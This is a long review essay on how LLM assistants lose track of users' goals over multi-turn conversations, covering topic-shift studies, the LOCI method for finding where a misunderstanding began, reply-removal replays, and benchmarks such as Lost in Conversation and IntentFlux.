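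In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested changes of topic with and without an announcement. They joined the beginnings of two unrelated conversations, so that the user abruptly changed topic, and made a second version with a phrase such as "switching gears" at the join. Ten models had to label each user message as continuing or changing the topic, and list any earlier messages relevant to that message. At a change, the correct list is empty, and the over-carry rate is the share of changes at which the model lists at least one message.

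The phrases made all ten models better at detecting changes, but the size of the improvement depended on the material. The conversations came from two sources, one with factual questions and the other with personal chat. On the factual questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.973 without the phrase and 0.977 with it, where 1 means it detected every change with no false alarms. In personal chat, where a change of subject is less obvious from the words, the phrase raised its score from 0.763 to 0.861. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came later in the conversation.

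A model could detect a change of topic and still treat the old topic as relevant. In personal chat, the phrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's detection score from 0.548 to 0.774, but the model still listed old messages as relevant at 93% of the changes. The equivalent in a transcript would be an assistant that says "Sure, new topic!" and then answers with details from the previous topic.

All ten models are now old. Their instructions also told them that each message might change the topic, which no real user would tell them. Sinha and colleagues didn't measure whether the old messages affected the answers. A bigger limitation is that the changes are abrupt. A question about turtle eggs in the middle of another subject clearly signals a new topic, even without "switching gears", and the right response is always to set aside the earlier messages. In stepwise movement, each message is relevant to the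 one before, so a model could correctly label every message as a continuation and still end up far from the task. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test this directly.

Some existing methods might help find such cases. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) applies a statistical topic model to all of a developer's messages so far and counts a shift when the probability of the opening topic falls by more than 5%. This can detect gradual shifts that no single message reveals. But it measures subject matter, so it might miss the change from the board to parents in turn 5, since both versions of the page are about the school budget.

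*Def-DTS* (2025) has separate labels for developing a topic, introducing a related one and changing the topic completely. A coder could use them to find runs of small shifts in topic and then check, at the end of each run, whether the assistant was still doing what the user had asked for.

### When the assistant changes the topic

Assistants can also steer conversations by making suggestions. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed about 756,000 exchanges from 300 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. They counted an attempt at steering whenever ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for information. Users followed the attempt in 18.3% of exchanges and didn't follow it in 24.6%, while the other 57.1% contained no attempt. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to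 almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o in 2024.

This is good evidence that assistants' suggestions now shape many conversations, but it doesn't show that users lose track of their original goals. The definition puts "Who will read this?", which helps with the user's task, in the same category as "Would you like a poem about it?", which departs from that task. Also, GPT-4o did the labelling and was right in only 75% of the cases people checked.

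Other studies suggest how the influence works. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote essays with an AI assistant that made either positive or critical suggestions. The critical assistant often brought up addiction, bullying and loneliness, while the positive one often brought up global connectivity. The essays leaned the same way, though not perfectly. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes a social chatbot that may try a new topic when the person gives a minimal answer such as "it was fine."

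An assistant can also help keep users on topic and in the conversation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people used either an ordinary assistant or one that asked about their circumstances. With the ordinary one, they were more likely to change topic or end the conversation early. This isn't necessarily a failure, since some of them may have had their answer.

None of these studies compares what users wanted at the start with what they had at the end, and that comparison is needed to call the result drift. Users can also change their minds because of a suggestion, and *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) allows for cases where an agent's response changes the user's goal without the user saying so.

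It helps to record who introduced each requirement in a transcript and whether the user accepted it. Suppose the assistant offers to write a version of the budget summary for the school newsletter and the user says yes. The newsletter version is now an active requirement, so writing it is not drift, even though the assistant suggested it. But accepting the offer didn't cancel the page for parents, so if the assistant writes only the newsletter version, it has treated a suspended task as a dropped one.

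## Finding the turn where the misunderstanding began

Suppose the user in the budget conversation answers turn 10 with "That's not what I asked for." The page in turn 10 is wrong, but the misunderstanding began earlier, perhaps in turn 6, when the assistant treated the change of readers as a point about style, or in turn 8, when it overlooked the withdrawal of the table. Her complaint fits both, and it would also fit a page that was too long. If the assistant now rewrites the page in a warmer tone, it revises turn 10 without correcting the earlier misunderstanding.

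An error can stay hidden for several turns because the replies in between don't depend on it. The assistant would have defined "fund balance" in turn 8 in much the same way for the board as for parents. Users also say little about how a conversation is going. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that about 82% gave no explicit feedback and 17% gave negative feedback. Many of the users who gave no feedback were presumably content, but users who haven't yet seen the effect of a misreading don't comment on it either.

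Some misreadings look like agreement. In a case from *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, a user in a frustrating coding session wrote that they would go back and unify the software framework one day, but that today they had to escape a loop. The assistant said "Got it" and promised a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", which ruled out work the user had only postponed. Models from ten families assessed the exchange, and none pointed out the reversal without help. One person supplied the case and judged all the answers, so it shows how hard such an error can be to notice but doesn't establish how often it happens.

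The turn that causes the trouble may also have been correct when the assistant wrote it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for code that uses UMAP, a technique for simplifying complex data. Three turns later the user writes "use t-SNE instead", referring to a similar technique. The model carries over a setting from the UMAP code, which causes a bug. With its earlier reply removed, the model writes correct code.

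### How people find the source

People seldom have to search far back for the turn where a misunderstanding began. Sacks and Schegloff observed in a manuscript from about 1971 that repair overwhelmingly starts within two turns of the trouble. A speaker who corrects a misreading also usually names it, so the listener doesn't have to search for it.

A listener who discovers the misreading on their own has more to work out. In *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference* (1995), McRoy and Hirst gave a computational account of this process as abduction, which means reasoning from a surprising fact to an explanation for it. An assistant that receives only a "no" is in the same position, often with more turns to search.

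### How LOCI scores earlier readings

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) proposed a method for finding the turn where a misunderstanding began, called LOCI ("Localization Of Corrupted Inferences"). LOCI separates the history (what the user and assistant wrote) from the assistant's working state (how it interpreted each exchange). If a user looking for a flight writes "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m., the history is right but the working state is wrong.

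Each exchange adds an applied constraint to the working state. An applied constraint is a rule that allows some candidates and excludes the rest. In the flight example, it excludes every evening flight, including the one the user wants. Every later proposal that fits the working state will therefore be wrong, however sensible the assistant's questions are. If the user rejects the only flight that fits all the constraints, at least one constraint must be wrong, but the rejection doesn't show which.

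LOCI takes each remaining candidate in turn and works out what would have gone wrong if the user wanted that one. If candidate x were the goal, every update that excludes x would be a misreading. The candidate gets a weight for each update i:

- Lᵢ(x) = ρᵢ if the update allows x.
- Lᵢ(x) = (1 − ρᵢ) × qᵢ(x) if the update excludes x.

Here ρᵢ is the prior reliability, the assumed probability that the assistant interpreted that exchange correctly. The error weight qᵢ(x) reflects how likely this particular misreading would be if the user wanted x. LOCI multiplies the weights for all the updates by p₀(x), the candidate's starting probability, and scales the results to add up to one across the candidates that the user hasn't rejected:

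b(x) = p₀(x) × ∏ᵢ Lᵢ(x) / Σₓ′ [p₀(x′) × ∏ᵢ Lᵢ(x′)]

This is the belief over possible goals. The corruption score of update i is then the total belief in the candidates that it excludes:

cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) × [1 − ℓ̃ᵢ(x)]

where ℓ̃ᵢ(x) is 1 if the update allows x and 0 if it excludes x.

### A small example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find her a hotel. She writes "nothing fancy", which the assistant records as under £80 a night (update 1). She wants to be near her conference, which it records as in the city centre (update 2). She is driving, which it records as needing a hotel car park (update 3). Hotel A fits all three, but she turns it down. Three equally likely hotels remain. Each update has a prior reliability of 0.8 and an error weight of 1.

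| Hotel | Conflicts with | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, £110 a night | Update 1 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.44 |
| C, outside the centre | Update 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.44 |
| D, £110 a night and no car park | Updates 1 and 3 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.11 |

Update 1 excludes B and D, so its score is about 0.56. Update 2 excludes only C and scores 0.44, and update 3 excludes only D and scores 0.11. The price limit is the most likely misreading.

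The scores add up to the expected number of wrong updates, which is about 1.11. The total can exceed 1 because more than one update can be wrong at once. If she wanted D, the assistant would have misread her on both price and parking, so the belief in D counts towards both scores.

Hotel D also breaks a tie between the two updates. A simpler method, which Morosini and colleagues call Counting, assumes a single error and counts how many candidates would become possible if the assistant dropped a given update. Dropping update 1 brings back B and dropping update 2 brings back C, so the two updates tie under Counting.

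LOCI then acts on the update with the highest score. If the score is low, it keeps the working state and the assistant continues. If the score is high, it masks the update, which means removing it without asking the user. If the score is in between, it verifies the update with the user, which takes one interaction. With thresholds of, say, 0.2 and 0.8, the assistant would ask "Does it have to be under £80?" If she says yes, B and D are ruled out, so C is the only hotel left and update 2 must be wrong. If she says no, the assistant drops the price limit, and B meets the remaining requirements.

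### How well LOCI works

Morosini and colleagues first tested LOCI on a version of Twenty Questions with planted errors, so they knew where each error was. The assistant chose yes/no questions from a fixed list to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place among 21 to 37 candidates. At each turn, with a set probability, the program applied the user's answer to a different question in a way that ruled out the target. The table shows how often each method ranked an invalid update first after a failure.

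| Planted errors | LOCI | Counting | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 71.9% | 73.7% | 29.6% |
| 10% chance per turn | 50.9% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| 50% chance per turn | 74.4% | 62.8% | 54.9% |

LOCI has a clear lead only at high error rates. At the highest rate, the average failed conversation had 2.7 invalid updates out of 5.2, so even a random choice was right more than half the time. Current assistants probably don't misread close to half of what users tell them, so Counting may do nearly as well as LOCI.

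In the next test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, wrote its own questions and played the user, so misreadings arose without anyone introducing them on purpose. Morosini and colleagues measured the recovery cost, the number of extra questions, checks and rejected guesses after the first failure. The table gives the average across the four kinds of target.

| Method | Recovery cost |
|---|---|
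| Start again | 41.8 |
| Verify updates in random order | 21.9 |
| Verify updates in Counting's order | 21.0 |
| Verify updates, latest first | 20.2 |
| Verify updates in LOCI's order | 12.0 |
| Mask updates in LOCI's order | 11.1 |
| LOCI, choosing between keep, verify and mask | 8.1 |

The full method cost 46–79% less than the best alternative, depending on the kind of target. Part of this saving came from skipping unnecessary checks, which the other methods couldn't do because they had no scores for deciding which checks to skip. When every method had to verify each suspect, LOCI still cost 35–50% less, which is a fairer measure of how well it finds errors.

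Llama did much worse when it had to find its own errors. Verifying updates in the order it suggested took 21.2 interactions, about as many as in a random order. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the beliefs behind the original misreadings may also have distorted the diagnosis, and they recommend a separate controller. They didn't test whether a stronger model could diagnose its own errors.

Whether the assistant should verify also depends on how easily it can get the information back. In dialogues about hotels, restaurants and attractions, the simulated user reliably answered questions about any single requirement. Masking every suspect took 2.1 interactions there, compared with 2.6 for the full method. In a version of Twenty Questions with 200 bird species, masking every suspect took 217 interactions, compared with 20.5 for the full method. An assistant can safely discard a hotel's price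 range if one question will recover it, but not the result of a long series of questions.

### What LOCI assumes

LOCI needs a finite list of candidates that includes what the user wants, and each reading must be written as a rule that allows or excludes each candidate. Hotels and flights fit this well. Nobody could list every possible budget summary, but you could list the choices behind it, such as whether it is for the board or for parents, whether it has a table, and whether it has a glossary. Those three choices give eight combinations. A language model might also propose candidates during the conversation. Morosini and colleagues note that some of these would have to contradict the assistant's existing readings, since otherwise they couldn't be used to find where it went wrong.

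The experiments also assume that verification is reliable. If a hurried user said yes to a mistaken restatement, LOCI would treat a wrong update as confirmed.

A more serious limit for studying drift is that the user's goal has to stay the same. Morosini and colleagues ended dialogues before any turn where the user revised or removed a requirement. In the budget conversation, the assistant's plan for the board was based on a correct reading of turn 1 and became wrong only at turn 5. A method that looks for misreadings could wrongly locate the error at turn 2, when the assistant actually failed to update its plan.

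The users in these experiments reject a proposal without saying what is wrong with it. Real users often explain the problem, so LOCI should help most when their complaints are vague.

### Removing or editing the assistant's earlier replies

Another way to look for the source of a misunderstanding is to change the assistant's earlier replies and generate the final answer again. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations in which the user revealed a task bit by bit, keeping the user's messages but deleting all the assistant's earlier replies. The success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls and from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths. Since nothing else changed, the model's earlier replies must have caused part of the failure.

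In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) found the same with questions about videos, even though the models could have checked their early guesses against the video frames, which stayed in the context window. Deleting the earlier replies of six models raised their accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points. The study also found direct evidence that an early error can cause a later one. When a wrong guess was planted in the earlier replies, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 28.9 points for the other models.

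Both studies used constructed tasks, whereas Huang and colleagues used real conversations. They found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers at least as good as those based on the full text. A language model classified 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (14.3%) as carrying over something harmful from earlier replies. The most common problem was following an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This was largely to be expected, because a model can hardly carry over code or false facts that are no longer in the conversation.

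Deleting all of the assistant's earlier replies also removes the ones that were helping. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". On tasks with a pass or fail result, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It improved results on tool calls and worsened them on programming, where the earlier replies probably contained useful code.

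They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the complete request. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements changed nothing, and about one in ten made the result worse. The effect of replacing a reply was almost unrelated to its distance from the user's final message, so checking the latest turns first is not a reliable shortcut. In two-thirds of the conversations that improved, replacing any one of several replies helped, so there may be no single turn where the trouble began.

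You can use the same procedure on a failed transcript if you have access to the model and a way to score the result. In the budget conversation, you could replace turns 2, 6 and 8 one at a time, keep the user's messages, and see which change produces a page for parents without a table. You also need an unedited rerun, because a failed conversation may succeed on a second attempt. When Li and colleagues made this comparison for 40 conversations with one model, editing still improved the average score by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, so one successful rerun is weak evidence about a turn. The replay also assumes that the user would have written the same messages after a different reply. If turn 6 had offered a new outline for parents, she might have corrected it there.

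Developers can also build such edits into an assistant. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ACR*, trained a controller that can correct a statement in place, cut the history back to the point where the reasoning went wrong, or repeat an important requirement at the end. They tested it on questions with fixed factual answers, which can be checked against an outside source, whereas only the user can confirm whether "nothing fancy" meant under £80.

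## Building a controlled test of whether the assistant keeps the current goal

To measure how often an assistant loses track of what users want, you need many conversations for which you know the right final answer beforehand. Replaying a failed conversation can't give you this rate, though it may show where that conversation went wrong.

Several recent tests take their design from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Philippe Laban and three colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce. The paper first appeared in 2025 and won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) provides the code for rerunning the experiment. The design has five steps:

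1. Choose a task with an answer that a program can check.
2. Divide the request into separate requirements.
3. Have a simulated user reveal the requirements, or change them, over several turns.
4. Mark the assistant's answer with the task's original grader.
5. Give the same model the complete final request in one turn (the clean condition) and compare the scores.

### Dividing a request into pieces

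In one problem, Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. He gains 12 an hour after melting, so the answer is five hours. Laban and colleagues turned this problem into five short messages, which they call shards. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four messages mention the sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours.

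The pieces must meet five conditions. Together they contain everything in the original request. The first piece states the overall aim, and the others make sense in any order. Each piece carries as little information as possible and stays close to the original wording.

A language model splits and rewords each request, and Laban and colleagues discard any that yields fewer than three pieces. They then check that no information was lost. They run the original request ten times, the pieces as a list in a single message ten times, and the same list in shuffled order ten times. They keep a request only if both lists reach at least 80% of the original's score. Finally, a person reads and edits the pieces, which takes about three hours for 100 requests.

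Some tasks don't suit this treatment. When Laban and colleagues revealed a German document two sentences at a time and asked for an English translation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as with the whole document. A model can translate two new sentences without revising the rest. Laban and colleagues expect trouble mainly when the assistant has to produce something new, the request has at least three requirements, and a late requirement can change the whole answer. The budget summary meets these conditions, since a change of readers affects nearly every sentence. No program could grade it fully, but one could check a few things, such as whether the page contains a table.

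### What happened to 15 models

The main experiment covered six tasks, each with 90 to 120 requests. Models wrote Python programs, database queries, calls to software tools, answers to school maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents. The 15 models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all of them now old. Each model attempted every request ten times in each of three conditions, which came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

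GPT-4o-mini usually played the user. It had every piece of the request and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the assistant's last reply. Nobody told the assistant that the request would arrive in pieces. Whenever the assistant attempted an answer, another program extracted it and passed it to the grader. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the user had nothing left to reveal.

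These are the average scores of GPT-4.1, out of 100:

| Task | Complete request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower when the request came one piece at a time than when it came complete. With all the pieces in one message, called the concatenated condition, models kept 95.1% of their original score. Rewording therefore explains little of the loss, though it hurt the smallest models more. The 39% is a relative drop, not 39 points. (The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but that would be a relative drop of 28% and doesn't match the table of results.)

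The scoring favoured conversations over complete requests, because a model could make an attempt after every message in a conversation and got credit for its best one, but had only one attempt at a complete request. A test where the user changes her mind should mark the last answer instead, because a model could give the right answer by luck before the change and a wrong one at the end.

Users in this experiment add requirements but never change or withdraw them, so any outdated idea the assistant acts on is its own guess. The result shows that models have trouble combining details that arrive separately. A different test is needed to show whether they can also discard requirements that no longer apply.

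### Separating ability from reliability

A model that scores 60 on average may do mediocre work every time, or it may do excellent work on some runs and fail on others. Laban and colleagues tell these apart by running each request N times and calculating three measures from the scores S₁ to S_N:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

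Suppose ten runs of one request score 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. Their mean, P, is 60. Their 90th percentile, A, is 90, and their 10th percentile is 20, so U is 90 − 20 = 70. A second model that scores 60 on every run also has a P of 60, but its A is 60 and its U is 0. Only the first model ever does the task well, though it often doesn't.

In the experiment, models' aptitude was on average 16% lower in conversations than with complete requests, but their unreliability was 112% higher. For a typical request, a model's good and bad runs differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly become less reliable in conversation, not less able.

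I would put this conclusion more cautiously, because four of the six tasks are marked only pass or fail. On those tasks, a model that passes two runs out of ten and a model that passes eight both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A large fall in the pass rate can therefore leave aptitude unchanged. If your test uses pass or fail marks, reporting how many runs passed for each request is clearer.

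Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's wording, doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. With the assistant's temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In conversations it fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the next message, and the conversations then diverge.

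### Four possible causes

From the simulated conversations, Laban and colleagues propose four causes, one of which is that models answer too early. On programming and maths tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Part of this gap may arise because a conversation stops as soon as an answer is right. If the fifths refer to the turns that actually took place, every successful first attempt automatically falls in the last fifth.

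Models may also rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. Their last attempts at programs, queries, captions and summaries in a conversation tended to be 20–300% longer than their answers to complete requests. Even the correct programs averaged 850 characters after a conversation and 668 after a complete request. Laban and colleagues read this "answer bloat" as a sign that models keep adding to old guesses when they should discard them. Length is indirect evidence, though. The replays that removed the assistant's earlier replies are a better test because they kept the user's messages the same.

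A third cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplies more documents each turn, so the citations show which turns a model drew on. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest turn and 13% to those from the first, but 8% each to those from the second and third. Models may also neglect a requirement mentioned once in the middle of a long chat, although citing a document is not quite the same as obeying an instruction.

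Last, models write too much. Laban and colleagues ranked the ten runs of each request by the length of the assistant's replies. The two runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the two with the longest scored 35.6. Long replies may contain more guesses that lead to errors later, but a model that has already lost track of the request may also write more. On tool-call tasks, the longest replies scored higher than the shortest, at 50.8 versus 41.5.

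Using a reasoning model helped little, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave out details, and that it could ask about them, also helped little, raising its average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 60.2.

### Whether one fact per turn is a fair test

Few people would ask about the snowball fight in five messages. If models get lost only because the user explains the problem so slowly, we can learn little from the result about ordinary use.

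To answer this objection, Laban and colleagues took 31 requests, each made up of eight pieces, and grouped the pieces into between one and eight messages. The task stayed the same and only the number of messages changed. The table shows the unreliability of the two models they tested.

| Number of messages | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 32 |
| 2 | 49 | 45 |
| 4 | 65 | 58 |
| 8 | 71 | 56 |

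Much of the damage appears when a request is split across just two messages, which is a normal way to send it. This answers the objection well, at least for these two models. It doesn't support the further claim that the size of the pieces makes little difference to reliability, since GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising after the second message. The requests were also more complicated than most, so even half of one contained a lot of information.

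People also leave things out. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chang and others gave people fully specified requests for a chatbot to carry out. The participants passed on the whole request only 34% of the time.

Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse than their simulated ones, because real users misunderstand terms, get frustrated and give up. Real conversations could also go better, because real users might correct the assistant, which the simulated user rarely did. For example, a real user who read "three hours" might reply that the snowballs melt. A test needs both a sound comparison and a simulated user that behaves enough like a person, and having one doesn't guarantee the other.

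### Adding changes of mind

*When Users Change Their Minds*, by Zhang and colleagues, presents IntentFlux, a benchmark that tests whether models can stop following old requirements. It uses much the same kinds of task, applies the additions, deletions and replacements described earlier, and has the original grader mark the answer against the final requirements.

The user misleads the assistant with variants, which are plausible values the user later replaces, and decoys, which are plausible requirements the user later withdraws. Zhang and colleagues keep a decoy only if following it would change the grader's verdict. Without this rule, an assistant could follow a withdrawn requirement and still get full marks.

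The snowball problem shows how you might apply the idea. The user first says that Jay makes 18 snowballs an hour and later changes this to 20. She also asks for 24 spare snowballs and then decides against them. The correct answer is still five hours, but these numbers make the likely mistakes easy to tell apart:

| Answer | What the assistant probably did |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | Used the active requirements |
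| 6 hours | Used the old rate of 18 an hour |
| 7 hours | Included the 24 spare snowballs |
| 3 hours | Ignored the melting |

If the user had asked for 12 spares instead, following that request would also have given six hours, so the answer wouldn't show which mistake the assistant had made.

IntentFlux has three levels of difficulty, which allow up to one, three or five variants of each requirement and up to the same number of decoys overall. The actual numbers were smaller in a trial with 627 tasks, where the hard conversations averaged 2.24 variants and 2.50 decoys. The hard conversations also averaged 37.1 turns, compared with 13.2 for the easy ones, so a lower score on the hard level could come from the changes, the length or both.

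The main results come from 125 tasks. Zhang and colleagues first calculate the share of tasks on which a model gets full marks. They then subtract the share for the conversations (drift) from the share for complete requests (clean):

gap = share with full marks (clean) − share with full marks (drift)

| Model | Complete request | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gap, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.448 |
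| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 | 0.408 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 | 0.360 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 | 0.344 |

The scores for complete requests look low because 42 of the 125 tasks are captions and summaries, on which full marks are nearly impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of them in either condition. On the other 83 tasks, it got full marks on 79 (95%) when given the complete request but only 33 (40%) in the hard conversations. The published gaps therefore understate how much changes of mind lower scores on tasks that a model can get fully right.

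A large gap doesn't prove that models obeyed stale requirements. When Zhang and colleagues read some of the conversations, they found that models often correctly left out a deleted requirement. In tool calls, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place. The gap includes these errors and any others made over the course of the conversation. A few cases may also be unfair to the models, since an audit could recover the intended final requirements from only 95% of the test conversations.

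The user's last message needs care as well. Zhang and colleagues ran another 100 tasks in which Qwen3.5-122B had to use tools for jobs such as arranging deliveries. It averaged 0.697 on complete requests and 0.594 after changes of mind. In a version where the simulated user summed up the final requirements before finishing, it scored 0.720 and the loss disappeared. A polite closing summary can thus give away the very thing the test is supposed to measure. (The share of tasks with full marks was 0.190 in all three versions, so the difference was only in partial credit.)

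### What the length-matched control shows

In the IntentFlux control conversations described earlier, the user only confirms the original request. These conversations have as many turns as the conversations with changes, and their user messages have a similar total length. The mean scores were 0.778 for the complete request, 0.734 for the control conversations and 0.469 for the conversations with changes.

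All three figures come from Qwen3.5-122B and include partial credit, so you can't compare them directly with the gaps in the table above. It is also unclear which difficulty level the 0.469 belongs to. The detailed results give this model mean scores of 0.288, 0.240 and 0.232 for easy, medium and hard conversations, and another experiment on medium conversations gives 0.367. The first three scores are identical to the model's full-mark rates, which isn't true of any other model, so they may be a mistake.

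The other seven models had mean scores between 0.400 and 0.569 on easy conversations, so 0.469 would fit the easy level best. If it is an easy-level score, the control shows that length does little harm in conversations of about 13 turns, but it wouldn't show this for the hard conversations, which are almost three times as long.

Maths was an exception to the overall result. On programs and database queries, Qwen3.5-122B did exactly as well in the control as on complete requests. On maths, it solved 20 of 21 complete problems but only 14 in the control and 14 when the user changed her mind, so something about the extra turns could explain the whole loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model committing to an answer too soon. Tack and colleagues found no such loss when they added turns without changes to GPT 5.1's maths conversations, so the problem may be specific to Qwen3.5-122B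 or to the constant confirmations.

### What each control rules out

The clean condition mainly rules out the possibility that the model can't do the task. It leaves several other explanations open, and each needs its own comparison.

| Other explanation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pieces lost information or had confusing wording | Original request and all the pieces in one message | 15 older models kept 95.1% of their score |
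| The final task was too hard | Conversation and complete final request | Eight models in IntentFlux did worse in conversation at every level |
| The change made the task harder | Original and changed tasks, both stated directly | Eight models averaged 91.7% and 90.9% in a test by Chen and colleagues |
| The conversation was too long | Equally long conversations with and without changes | Qwen3.5-122B lost far less without changes than with them, except in maths |
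| The difference was chance | Repeated runs, or the same tasks in both conditions with an interval for the difference | The 95% interval for the smallest hard gap in IntentFlux runs from 0.264 to 0.432 |

Chance affects small tests the most. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 requests when each is given complete, and 74 when the same requests are spread over a conversation. If 16 requests passed only when complete and 10 passed only in conversation, the six-point gap comes entirely from those 26. A fair coin tossed 26 times would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so the gap would be weak evidence of drift. Stronger evidence would require more tasks, or several runs of each.

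Chen and colleagues, who tested proposals that the user accepts or rejects, made another useful comparison by putting the proposal and the decision into the same message as the complete request. In one of their problems, a chef buys four bags of onions. The user suggests two bags instead, then says to ignore that. The proposal shouldn't affect the answer, but average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2%.

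When the user spread the request over several turns, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by a similar amount, from 55.4% to 47.4%. So some errors that seem to be caused by conversation come from difficulty working out which statements still count, which can happen within a single message. A test that compares only complete requests with conversations would not detect this.

Chen and colleagues can also trace some errors to a particular value. In another problem, Jairus earns $0.80 a task and Jenny $0.50, both do 20 tasks, and the user proposes and then rejects $0.90 for Jairus. The correct answer is $6, but GPT-5.6-Luna answered $8, which would be correct if Jairus earned $0.90.

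### Where newer models stand

Laban's team later repeated the original experiment with models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the average accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The real improvement may be smaller. The article describes the comparison as one between sending the pieces in separate messages and sending them all in one, and the older models lost about 36% by that measure.

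Chen and colleagues reused 414 of the original tasks in September 2026. The table shows the percentage of these tasks that two of their newer models solved without any change of mind, first as a complete request and then over several turns.

| Task | GPT-5.6-Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 96.0 → 93.0 | 97.0 → 88.0 |
| Maths | 95.1 → 76.7 | 95.1 → 65.0 |
| Database queries | 94.4 → 43.0 | 94.4 → 42.1 |
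| Tool calls | 86.5 → 41.3 | 95.2 → 51.0 |

GPT-5.6-Luna has nearly closed the gap in programming, perhaps because developers have trained recent models for long coding sessions. The other rows look no better than the 2025 results, but I would be wary of the database scores. Five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database problems over several turns, despite differing greatly in size. That suggests a shared obstacle, such as a detail that the simulated user failed to pass on. The clean condition in this test can't show whether that happened because it uses the original wording, but a run with all the pieces in one message would.

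The effect also appears outside the original six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) spread factual questions over several turns and tested ten models. Without access to documents, their average score for matching the correct answer fell from 0.230 to 0.190. Letting them look up documents raised the scores but didn't remove the gap.

Two tests from autumn 2026 cover newer models but measure something different. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, on 490 scenarios, and each model passed between 42.86% and 59.59% of them. In one scenario, a beginner asks for an Excel sheet to track stock, then for barcode scanning, links to a payment system and demand forecasting, and finally for a timetable to build it all in a couple of months. To pass, the assistant has to recognise that this is now a large software project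 and reject the timetable.

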